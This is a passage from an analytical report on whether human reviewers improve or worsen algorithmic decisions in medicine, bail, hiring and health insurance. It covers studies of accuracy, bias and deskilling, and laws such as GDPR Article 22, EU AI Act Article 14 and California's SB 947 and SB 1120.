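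However, doctors with access to a recommendation may not have read it. If many ignored it, the study mostly compares doctors alone with AI alone. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists further limits of what appears to be the same study. The patients had simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and used a virtual urgent care service. The AI's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, so a clinic would still need doctors for those patients. The experts who judged the recommendations were not blinded, so their opinion of AI may have influenced their ratings.

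Even that study measured what experts thought of the treatment, not whether patients recovered. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji argues that medicine has often improved such measures without improving health. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI adviser led to better records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. Better diagnostic scores, then, may not mean better health. But the trial isn't evidence for favoring doctors over AI, because it didn't test how patients would have fared if the AI had decided alone.

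In a 2023 randomized trial that the JAMA article cites, patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it as usual. Part of the benefit may come from the AI being available every day, which a test of diagnostic skill wouldn't measure. But the trial compared AI with ordinary care, so it can't show whether having a doctor approve each change would have made the doses safer or only delayed them.

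Wachter also objects that doctors do more than diagnose. They deliver grim prognoses and help patients choose between treatments, so the objection applies however accurate the AI is. Wachter compares them to doormen, whom people once expected automatic doors to replace. Expensive buildings still employ doormen, who also take in packages and listen to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that nobody dies because a building keeps its doorman. A simpler reply, for mandatory review, is that a doctor can explain a prognosis without having the power to change the AI's diagnosis. The objection is a reason to keep doctors, but it supports giving them a veto only if patients would lose something without it.

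### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become less accurate after working with an AI for several years. The JAMA article cites evidence that endoscopists lost some proficiency after working with AI-assisted colonoscopy. It uses this as a further argument against supervision, since a doctor who rarely diagnoses without help will become worse at spotting an AI's mistakes.

The same evidence can support the opposite policy. If a hospital lets AI decide alone, its doctors will get even less practice at diagnosis, and they may be unable to take over when the system breaks down or doesn't recognize a disease. That concern is a reason to keep doctors diagnosing, but approving an AI's answers gives them little practice. Doctors who are required to review AI diagnoses could therefore still lose the skill that justified giving them the job.

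It might matter whether doctors answer before or after they see an AI's analysis. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who answered before seeing it had to reach a diagnosis themselves, which at least keeps them in the habit of doing so. They took an average of 57 seconds longer per case than the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first, though that difference could have been due to chance. Their overall scores were not significantly lower, but they scored 8.9% lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's treatment.

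Having the doctor answer first can also make the AI less useful as an independent check, because this version of the AI saw the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it and the doctor see each other's answers.

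These experiments were too short to show how quickly skill declines. The doctors in that trial had one hour, and most participants in the 106 earlier experiments had a single session. A hospital that keeps reviewers because they catch errors now would have to measure their performance again after some years of working with the system, ideally including some cases where they can't see the system's answer.

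## Whether average accuracy is the right measure

Nearly all the comparisons of experts, rules and reviewers measure each one's average accuracy in predicting a recorded outcome over many cases. Under Premise 3, this is the right standard for choosing between them. A critic can accept all the results and still reject the standard, because the recorded outcome may not be what matters, or because an average may be a poor way to judge a decision about one person.

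### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of these algorithms, using records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need.

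Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified people for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

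The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including trouble getting to appointments, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. Suppose two patients each have five chronic illnesses, and next year's care will cost $12,000 for one but $10,200 for the other, who can't get time off work to see a doctor. A rule that predicted costs perfectly would rank the second patient lower, so predicting costs more accurately wouldn't help her.

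Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a study, the original algorithm might well have predicted costs more accurately than doctors, but the hospital could not have used that result to determine who needed help.

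The obvious remedy is to predict something better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the patients with the highest 3% of scores:

| Outcome the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
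| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Black patients made up 26.7% of those picked by the algorithm that predicted illness, almost twice their share under the one that predicted total costs. That is still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm can only predict. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost instead, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score.

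This hospital also had a form of human review. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who saw further information and considered whether to enroll them. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, random selection would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain, while selecting those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled, so the doctors weren't solely responsible for the result. But selecting patients by predicted illnesses would have corrected far more of the bias than the doctors' review did.

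That remedy was available because the hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results. Courts have no comparable record of crime. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, a critique of decisions that use machine learning to predict people's futures, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out that developers of pretrial tools use arrests or crime reports because they can't observe crime directly. They add that heavier policing probably biases these records against Black people.

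Suppose that 30 of every 100 people released in each of two neighborhoods commit a crime, and that the police arrest 20 of the 30 in one neighborhood and 10 of the 30 in the other. A rule could predict arrests accurately and still rate the first neighborhood twice as dangerous, even though both have the same crime rate. Checking the rule against more arrests would not reveal the mistake.

Sometimes an agency can start recording a better outcome. An employer that has judged salespeople only by their sales could ask colleagues how helpful each one is, and build a new rule a few years later. When that is impossible, premise 3 fails, because accuracy on the recorded outcome doesn't show accuracy on the one that matters. But this isn't evidence that reviewers do better. Judges mostly learn about reoffending from arrests too, so a court in this position can't show whether its judges predict crime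 better or worse than its algorithm does.

### One prediction and several aims

Many decisions have more than one purpose. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) describes research on how agencies prioritize applicants for housing vouchers. The priority categories reflected ideas about who deserves help, a preference for people with local ties, and concern for applicants' health. Scoring those decisions by a single outcome, such as whether the applicant later became homeless, would make some of them look like bad predictions when they were meant to serve another purpose.

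The study of 62 bail judges compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone wouldn't look like a lack of skill. But a judge and an algorithm with the same release rate can still disagree about whom to release. Suppose both release 80 of 100 defendants, and 79 of their choices are the same. For the last place, the algorithm picks a man with a 20% risk of missing court, while the judge picks a woman with a 40% risk because she looks after two small children. The judge's choice raises the expected number of missed court dates by 0.2, and the comparison counts the whole increase as a lack of skill. Yet the judge may have estimated both risks correctly and decided that the children mattered more than the added risk.

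Whether she made an error depends on what the law allows her to consider. If the only lawful aim is to prevent misconduct, as in the city that study examined, her decision was an error, even if it was kind. If the law lets her consider the children, counting missed court dates is the wrong way to judge it.

An agency can meet much of this objection by stating its aims. It could decide how much additional risk it will accept to keep a parent at home, and apply that limit to every parent. Researchers could then score both the judge and the rule on risk and keeping parents at home combined. They can also check whether a claimed priority is real, since a judge who cares about children should release parents more often than other people with the same risk. The study also found that the weaker judges released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case of serious violence, which no aim of bail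 would justify.

Choosing a measure is harder when people can't agree on the aims. Wang and colleagues argue that human decision-making, though messy, lets people keep deliberating about values, whereas an algorithm applies one answer everywhere as if everyone had accepted it. This is a real disadvantage of using a rule. But a bail hearing that lasts less than five minutes doesn't allow much deliberation either. Each judge can apply her own priorities without stating them, so a defendant's freedom may depend on who is working that day. A legislature could debate priorities in public before adopting a rule, and again when the results come in.

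### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Hoffman and Beck compared their parole score to a rain forecast. A forecast is enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella because carrying one doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have found no policy problem that works this way. Parole boards, colleges and hospitals act to change outcomes, and the people most likely to have a bad outcome aren't always the ones who would benefit most from help.

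Wang and colleagues describe two students who may drop out, one because of poor grades and the other because of a planned move to another city. Suppose the student who is moving has an 80% chance of leaving, which an adviser could reduce to 78%. The student with poor grades has a 50% chance, which an adviser could reduce to 25%. If the college has an adviser for only one of them and follows a perfectly accurate table of dropout risk, it will help the student who is moving, although the student with poor grades would gain more than twelve times as much.

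Grove and Meehl argue that choosing an intervention already involves a prediction, even when a therapist is deciding whether to stay silent or offer an interpretation. Experienced therapists who are asked why they chose a particular remark usually say that such remarks tend to work. Grove and Meehl are right, but the choice requires two predictions, one of what will happen with the intervention and one of what will happen without it. An ordinary actuarial table gives only one figure, the rate of the outcome among earlier people under whatever treatment they happened to receive.

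Average accuracy can be dangerously misleading. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to return to the hospital. These patients were at low risk because hospitals had often put them in intensive care. A hospital that gave them less care because of the prediction would remove the treatment that had protected them.

An expert can make the same mistake, since a doctor who sees asthma patients recover in intensive care doesn't see how they would have done on an ordinary ward. The difference between predicting and intervening therefore weakens the case for rules but doesn't strengthen the case for experts. An adviser who talks to a student might learn of the planned move, but the college could also ask every student about such plans and add the answer to the rule.

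An agency that assigns help at random can compare similar people with and without it, estimate how much the help changes outcomes for different kinds of people, and build a rule from those estimates. Liu and colleagues mention a pilot study of such a tool, which recommended the employment program with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. The study gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to the tool, but they largely ignored its recommendations, so the trial couldn't show much about whether following them would have helped.

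Results for students also suggest that accurate prediction isn't enough. According to Liu and colleagues, an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect. A six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University found that data-guided advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial tested the whole advising program, so we don't know how much of the gain came from better predictions rather than the advice.

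Wang and colleagues conclude that systems of this kind are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to prove otherwise. Their seven objections include poorly chosen outcomes and the gap between prediction and intervention, and they find at least partial evidence of all seven in each of the eight systems they review. Requiring that proof seems reasonable for a college that plans to assign advisers by risk score. But Wang and colleagues also describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative has comparable flaws or causes other serious harm. A college that rejects the score should therefore ask for the same kind of evidence that its advisers choose the right students.

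The objection matters more for some actions than for others. Jailing a defendant before trial is closer to the umbrella case than advising a student is, because someone in jail can hardly miss a court date. Even so, predicting who will miss court doesn't identify the people who would turn up if somebody reminded them or gave them a ride. Comparing how well judges and an algorithm choose between release and jail can't show whether release or jail is a good way to get people to court.

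### The unique person and the average

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought it was a mistake to apply group frequencies to individuals. He argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. In his view, the causes at work in that delinquent's own life make it certain that he will reoffend or certain that he won't. In a passage that Recht reproduces from Meehl's book, Allport concludes that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial."

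Grove and Meehl reply with a story about a mad dictator who makes you play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers. You must choose between one with live rounds in five of its six chambers and one with a live round in only one. If you survive a single shot, you go free. Hardly anyone would ignore the odds because there will be only one shot. The story is also a reply to Allport's point about certainty. Once the cylinder has stopped, the next chamber is definitely loaded or definitely empty, but the odds are still the best guide for someone who can't see inside.

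Recht also quotes the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who argued in 1952 that uniqueness would undermine clinical judgment as well. If patients were too different to be counted together, a doctor couldn't learn how to treat one from what had happened to earlier ones.

It can be hard to decide which group's average to use when making a prediction about a person. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with the chance that Meehl, then 75, would die within a year. An actuary could start with the death rate for white men of that age. Accounting for his damaged heart valve raises the rate, accounting for his daily five-mile walk lowers it, and accounting for his enlarged heart raises it again. Each rate is correct for the group it describes, and Meehl belonged to all of these groups.

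One traditional answer is to use the narrowest group that still has enough members for a stable rate. Grove and Meehl find this unsatisfactory because stability is a matter of degree, so two competent statisticians could choose different groups and give the same person different risks. Wang and colleagues cite research on predicting missed court dates in which defendants with the same true risk could end up in very different risk categories. These problems are a good reason to distrust small differences between scores, but a weaker reason to prefer an expert, who also compares the person with a group of earlier cases, usually without saying which.

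Recht calls the contest between experts and statistical rules "a rigged game" because the method of scoring predictions determines which procedure is best, an idea he terms metrical determinism. No forecaster with the same facts can get a better average score than a rule that gives each group its true rate. In his view, agreeing to judge by the average score therefore virtually decides the contest before any expert has made a prediction.

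This is true of the best possible rule, but the scoring didn't guarantee that rules as crude as Burgess's would do well. Experts with extra facts could have won, and occasionally did.

It is also hard to judge a method without averaging over cases, because the outcome of any one decision depends partly on luck. Someone who must choose a method in advance, without knowing which cases each gets wrong, has the same reason to pick the more accurate one as a person forced to play Russian roulette has to pick a revolver with one round over one with several.

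That reasoning can fail for people who know more about which cases the rule gets wrong. Suppose a rule is right about 90% of the 800 people in one group and 40% of the 200 people in another, which makes it right about 80% overall. An expert is right about 78% of both groups. The rule has the better average, but everyone in the smaller group has good reason to want the expert. Using the rule for the larger group and the expert for the smaller one would give 876 correct predictions out of 1,000, compared with 800 for the rule alone. An agency can't find such differences unless it measures accuracy separately for each group. If the groups are races, using a different method for each may be unfair in another way, and repairing the rule would be better.

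Recht is more convincing when he says that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that actuarial scoring doesn't capture, and that forcing every decision into a form a machine can handle narrows the choices people see. Wang and colleagues give an example from criminal justice, where incarceration is easier to frame as a prediction problem than rehabilitation is. A court could compare for years how well judges and algorithms decide whom to detain without asking whether treatment would have prevented more crime.

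### Reasons that do not concern outcomes

Some reasons for wanting a human decision would remain even if the algorithm had the best possible results. A defendant may believe that the court owes him a hearing before someone who can change the decision, or an explanation he can understand and dispute, whether or not either improves accuracy. Grove and Meehl discuss a related complaint, that statistical prediction treats a person as an object. They reply that a doctor who prescribes penicillin because studies favor it can still listen with sympathy, and that a clinician who uses a less accurate method to preserve a warm relationship is putting his own feelings ahead of the patient's good. This is a good answer to that clinician, but it doesn't answer the defendant, who wants to be heard by someone with power over his case and may get little from a kind conversation with someone who has none.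 Studies of accuracy can't show whether the court owes him that hearing, but they can help to show how much worse the results are when judges can override the algorithm. In the mid-Atlantic city, overrides led to about two or three more people in every hundred released missing court or being arrested again.

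## What laws on human review require, and what the evidence says about them

Premise 4 of the case against mandatory review is that a legal requirement of review lowers accuracy and brings nothing that outweighs the loss. How plausible this is depends on what the law requires, and four current laws require quite different things:

| Law | In force | Decisions covered | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
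| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Since 2018 | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Take part in each decision or, under some exceptions, review it on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Decisions made with "high-risk" AI systems | Be able to override the system |
| California SB 947 | From July 2027 | Firing or disciplining workers mainly on a system's output | Corroborate each decision |
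| California SB 1120 | Since January 2025 | Refusing, delaying or changing insured care as not medically necessary | Decide each case, as a qualified health professional |

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, this is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes the right.

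*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions that allow a fully automated decision: the person has expressly consented, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or EU or national law authorizes it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, according to the official text as reproduced by DATUREX, a data protection firm. A lender with an applicant's express consent can reject her automatically, as long as she can ask a person to review the decision afterward. If no exception applies, a person has to take part before the rejection takes effect.

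The article doesn't specify how much that person has to do. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that any nominal involvement satisfies the letter of such laws, which gives an organization a reason to have someone approve decisions without reading them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that when this happens, people lose the GDPR's protections against automated decisions and may learn very little about how the organization decided.

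Regulators have tried to close this gap. Green quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The UK has gone further by putting a similar test into law. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 there. Under the new text, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

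The EU's version may change too. The European Commission has proposed amendments that EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, criticized for making Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The existing wording still applies, since talks with the European Parliament will begin only once Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

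### The power to override under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, lending and the courts. It mostly requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Those people generally don't have to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

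Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't mention algorithm aversion. Reviewers who follow it closely might therefore be well prepared to catch an algorithm's errors but not to avoid adding errors of their own.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. The EU adopted changes to its AI rules on June 29, 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The changes postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Researchers therefore can't yet study how reviewers behave under Article 14.

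### Firing workers and refusing care

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on September 30, 2026. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill because he thought its rules were too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

The new act, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies on the system "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the system's output if that person is unable to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The act covers statistical models that produce a score, so a computerized actuarial table could be covered.

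The required review may miss errors in the underlying data. An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final text lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse's system recommends firing a packer because her scanner recorded 60 parcels an hour instead of the usual 100. A reviewer who looks at the scanner's log would notice if the system had miscalculated the rate. But if the scanner was faulty, the log would be wrong too. To find that out, the reviewer would have to talk to the packer or her supervisor, which the act allows but doesn't require.

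An employer might also claim that the system was only one factor in the decision, since the act doesn't define "primarily". If the case goes to the state's Labor Commissioner or to court, the employer has to prove that claim or show that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

Under SB 1120, a California law on health insurance, an algorithm may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issue must make that decision, taking the patient's own history and circumstances into account.

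Both California laws apply to decisions that hurt someone, so they are easier to defend than a requirement to review every decision. Suppose that wrongly refusing a treatment is four times as bad as wrongly paying for one. A physician who reverses an algorithm's refusals then does more good than harm if more than 20% of the reversals are right, by the break-even arithmetic for overrides. But the insurer could also reduce wrongful refusals by having the algorithm refuse less often. Physician review justifies the extra time only if physicians are better than the adjusted algorithm at choosing which refusals to reverse.

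### Green's two objections

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about controversial American risk tools. Twenty of the 41 restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasize officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

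Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Many policies recommend explaining the algorithm's output to reviewers, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same risk score.

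Green argues that the task is badly conceived, because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. He thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one. This is plausible when the reviewer has to forecast crime or illness, but less so when the algorithm has used a wrong fact that the reviewer can look up. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny County hotline workers overrode many faulty scores. The evidence about judges is also mixed. Detaining more people than an algorithm recommends is an error only if the judge overstates the risk or puts too little weight on a defendant's freedom. It is much harder to justify treating Black defendants more harshly than others with the same scores.

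The second objection is that a promise of human review makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the risk tool COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so judges have no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to make a difference.

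Review can also shift the blame for an algorithm's errors onto the people who use it. After the Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose the system were more responsible for the arrest than the officers who used it.

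These cases show that a reviewer can serve as an excuse for approving a bad algorithm, but not how often lawmakers approve one they would have rejected without a reviewer. If the Wisconsin court would otherwise have kept COMPAS out of sentencing, it allowed the tool because of the promise that judges would keep their discretion. But if a legislature would have allowed a faulty tool anyway, a reviewer might catch some of its errors.

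Green uses much of the same evidence as the case against mandatory review but reaches a different conclusion. He opposes letting governments rely on algorithms alone. He thinks an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Repealing a review requirement would leave a faulty algorithm in use with nobody checking it.

### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

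Green mostly asks whether reviewers correct mistakes and add judgment that an algorithm lacks. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play. (They cite Green for the claim that over forty American policies require human involvement, but the documents he reviewed come from many countries.) The last column of this table is not from their list and gives this report's assessment of whether each role requires a person in every case.

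| Role | Purpose | Does it require a person in every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias, or a poor fit with unusual situations | Only if nobody can tell which cases are likely to be wrong |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | No, but someone must be available and in practice |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Mainly when the decision goes against someone |
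| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Perhaps, if an automated decision is itself an insult |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | No, a named official can answer for the whole system |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that somebody acted | Perhaps, though a signature may be all it produces |
| Friction | Slow decisions down | Only where speed is dangerous |
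| "Warm body" | Preserve someone's job | No, the person could do other work |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | No, only when people need help |

Crootof and colleagues criticize lawmakers for often adding a person without saying what the person is for, though they take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide. They call one version of this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an engineering phrase about what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice something an algorithm does badly, add a person to make up for it, and overlook the new problems that arise when the two work together. The experiments in which people with an AI did worse than the AI alone show such problems.

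Supporters of SB 947 wanted human review to serve more than one purpose. The California Assembly analysis emphasized independent corroboration, which is meant to correct errors. The head of the state's labor federation asked the governor to "protect the dignity of work", according to a statement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. If a study found that reviewers made firing decisions less accurate, it would undermine the argument about correcting errors but leave the argument about dignity largely intact. If a reviewer signed every dismissal without reading it, the worker would get neither a check of the facts nor a person's attention.

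### What a requirement changes

Premise 4 requires that the law cause the loss of accuracy. Green notes that people usually make the final decision already when governments use algorithms in high-stakes areas such as criminal justice and child welfare. Where they do, adopting or repealing a ban on solely automated decisions would change nothing. The best evidence of harmful overrides comes from 62 bail judges, who had the final say because deciding bail is a judge's job. To remove their power to override, a legislature would have to change the law on bail rather than a law on algorithms.

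Where a requirement does add a reviewer, its effect depends on what the reviewer does. A reviewer who approves everything adds expense and delay without changing accuracy. If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and each approval takes five minutes, reviewers spend about 8,300 hours on them, roughly a year's work for five people. The delay may matter more than the salaries to people who are sick or in jail while they wait. Green describes the incentive to approve decisions unread but doesn't measure how often agencies do so. High rates of agreement aren't enough to show it, because a careful reviewer of a good algorithm will also agree with it most of the time.

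Some of the guidance in Green's survey doesn't account for this. It treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. If an algorithm is right in 97% of cases, a perfect reviewer would override it in the other 3%. If a regulator expects overrides in 10% of cases and the agency complies, at least seven of every hundred decisions will be wrongly overridden, and accuracy can't rise above 93%. The agency would do better to ignore the expectation. The legal standard could therefore cause the loss described in premise 4, although no study has tested whether agencies respond to such guidance by overriding more.

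A reviewer who catches faults can raise accuracy, as the Allegheny workers' response to wrong scores suggests. Laws can encourage this by specifying what to check. SB 947 calls for the reviewer to corroborate the output, for instance against a personnel file or an employee's work. Such a reviewer looks for wrong facts rather than making a rival prediction. A general requirement of "meaningful" involvement allows either, and the evidence for rival predictions is much less encouraging.

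### When nobody has tested the algorithm locally

Defenders of mandatory review can argue that an agency often has no evidence that an algorithm is more accurate than its own staff in the place where it will be used. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did much worse at the University of Michigan's hospital than Epic had reported. Green lists high error rates in government algorithms for criminal justice, education, policing and welfare. A legislature that writes one rule for thousands of organizations can't check each of their algorithms, so it may reasonably require human review by default.

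This is a good reason not to let an untested algorithm decide alone. Until the agency has tested the algorithm, it also supports reviewing every case, since nobody yet knows where the algorithm goes wrong. Neither Article 22 nor SB 947 exempts an algorithm that has proved more accurate than the people who review it, although an EU country could authorize such a system by law under one of Article 22's exceptions. A review requirement based on doubt about the algorithm ought to end once testing has removed that doubt, and return if the population or the software changes.

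The same doubt applies to the reviewers. An agency that has never measured its algorithm has probably never measured its staff's overrides either, and the best bail judges did much better than the worst. If the reviewers made the decisions before the algorithm, keeping them is still a sensible default, because the agency has seen the results of their decisions. That reason doesn't apply to a newly hired reviewer who has five minutes for each case.

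### Faults that repeat across thousands of cases

An algorithm can also repeat a mistake far more often than any one person could. A caseworker who misreads a date makes the wrong decision for one family, but a database query that wrongly returns zeros may give every family whose record depends on it the wrong score on the same day. Average accuracy can hide this difference, since 1,000 scattered mistakes lower it as much as 1,000 mistakes from one fault. Mistakes from one fault may all affect the same kind of person, but they are easier to prevent once somebody finds the cause.

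Reviewers can find a fault by checking a random sample of decisions instead of every one. Suppose a fault reverses one in every hundred of an agency's 100,000 decisions. A random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one reversed decision. If reviewers recognized only half of the wrong decisions they saw, they would need to check about 600 for the same chance of catching one. They would also have to report what they found, because correcting individual cases doesn't guarantee that anyone repairs the system. Allegheny County's hotline workers were already departing from faulty scores before the county discovered the problem with its database.

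Checking every decision helps people before anyone finds the fault, but if faults are rare, the harm from reviewers' other overrides can outweigh this benefit. Repeated faults therefore justify reviewing every case mainly where the harm is hard to undo, such as jail or missed urgent treatment, and where reviewers have a fact they can check. When an agency can easily reverse a decision, finding the fault quickly and reopening the affected cases would achieve most of the benefit.

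### Whether review makes algorithms more acceptable

Requiring human review could also raise accuracy indirectly, by persuading people to use a good algorithm they would otherwise reject. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this in 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and summarize the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students read short profiles of other people and predicted how well each had done on a math test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from human participants in an earlier study. The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average, with a typical error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

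Students preferred the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and 73% of the time when they could adjust it. Those who could adjust estimates were more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate overall. For the algorithm's estimates alone, the loss was not statistically significant. The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust estimates with large errors, they tended to change them less.

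A supervisor who is supposed to catch serious mistakes should do the opposite. But the students had little chance of recognizing those mistakes, because the model's error would be large when someone's score was unusual for their profile, and the students saw only the profile. The experiment is therefore a better test of reviewers who second-guess a prediction than of reviewers who can check whether a fact is wrong.

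It also shows roughly how small the accuracy loss from adjustments must be for greater use to offset it. Suppose an algorithm is right ten percentage points more often than the alternative, and letting people adjust it raises its use from 66% to 73% of cases. The additional use adds 0.7 points to overall accuracy. If adjustments lower accuracy by more than about one point in the cases where people use the algorithm, the gain disappears. In the experiment itself, greater use could not improve accuracy, because the algorithm and the human source were equally good.

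The defense is stronger when the alternative is no algorithm. The same algorithm could lose up to ten points to bad overrides and still be worth using if a legislature would ban it unless a person reviewed its decisions. Such a ban is possible, since Green reports that people find decisions by algorithms less fair and trustworthy, and that crowds have protested against them. But the students in Zurich were choosing a tool to help them with a task, so their preference for an adjustable algorithm doesn't show that a defendant or a patient would accept a decision more readily because an official could have changed it. The experiment also compared full freedom to adjust with none, so it can't show whether people would be satisfied with less, such as a right to ask for review after a decision goes against them.

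## Ways to use human judgment without a veto in every case

An agency can use what its experts know without letting them overrule the algorithm whenever they disagree. It can treat their judgments as data, narrow their power to override, or reserve that power for certain cases or people. These arrangements guard against different kinds of bad overrides, and researchers have tested some far more than others.

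### The expert's rating as one more input

Mechanical synthesis, another of Sawyer's terms, reverses the order of clinical synthesis. The expert judges the case first, and a formula then makes the final prediction using that judgment as one of its inputs.

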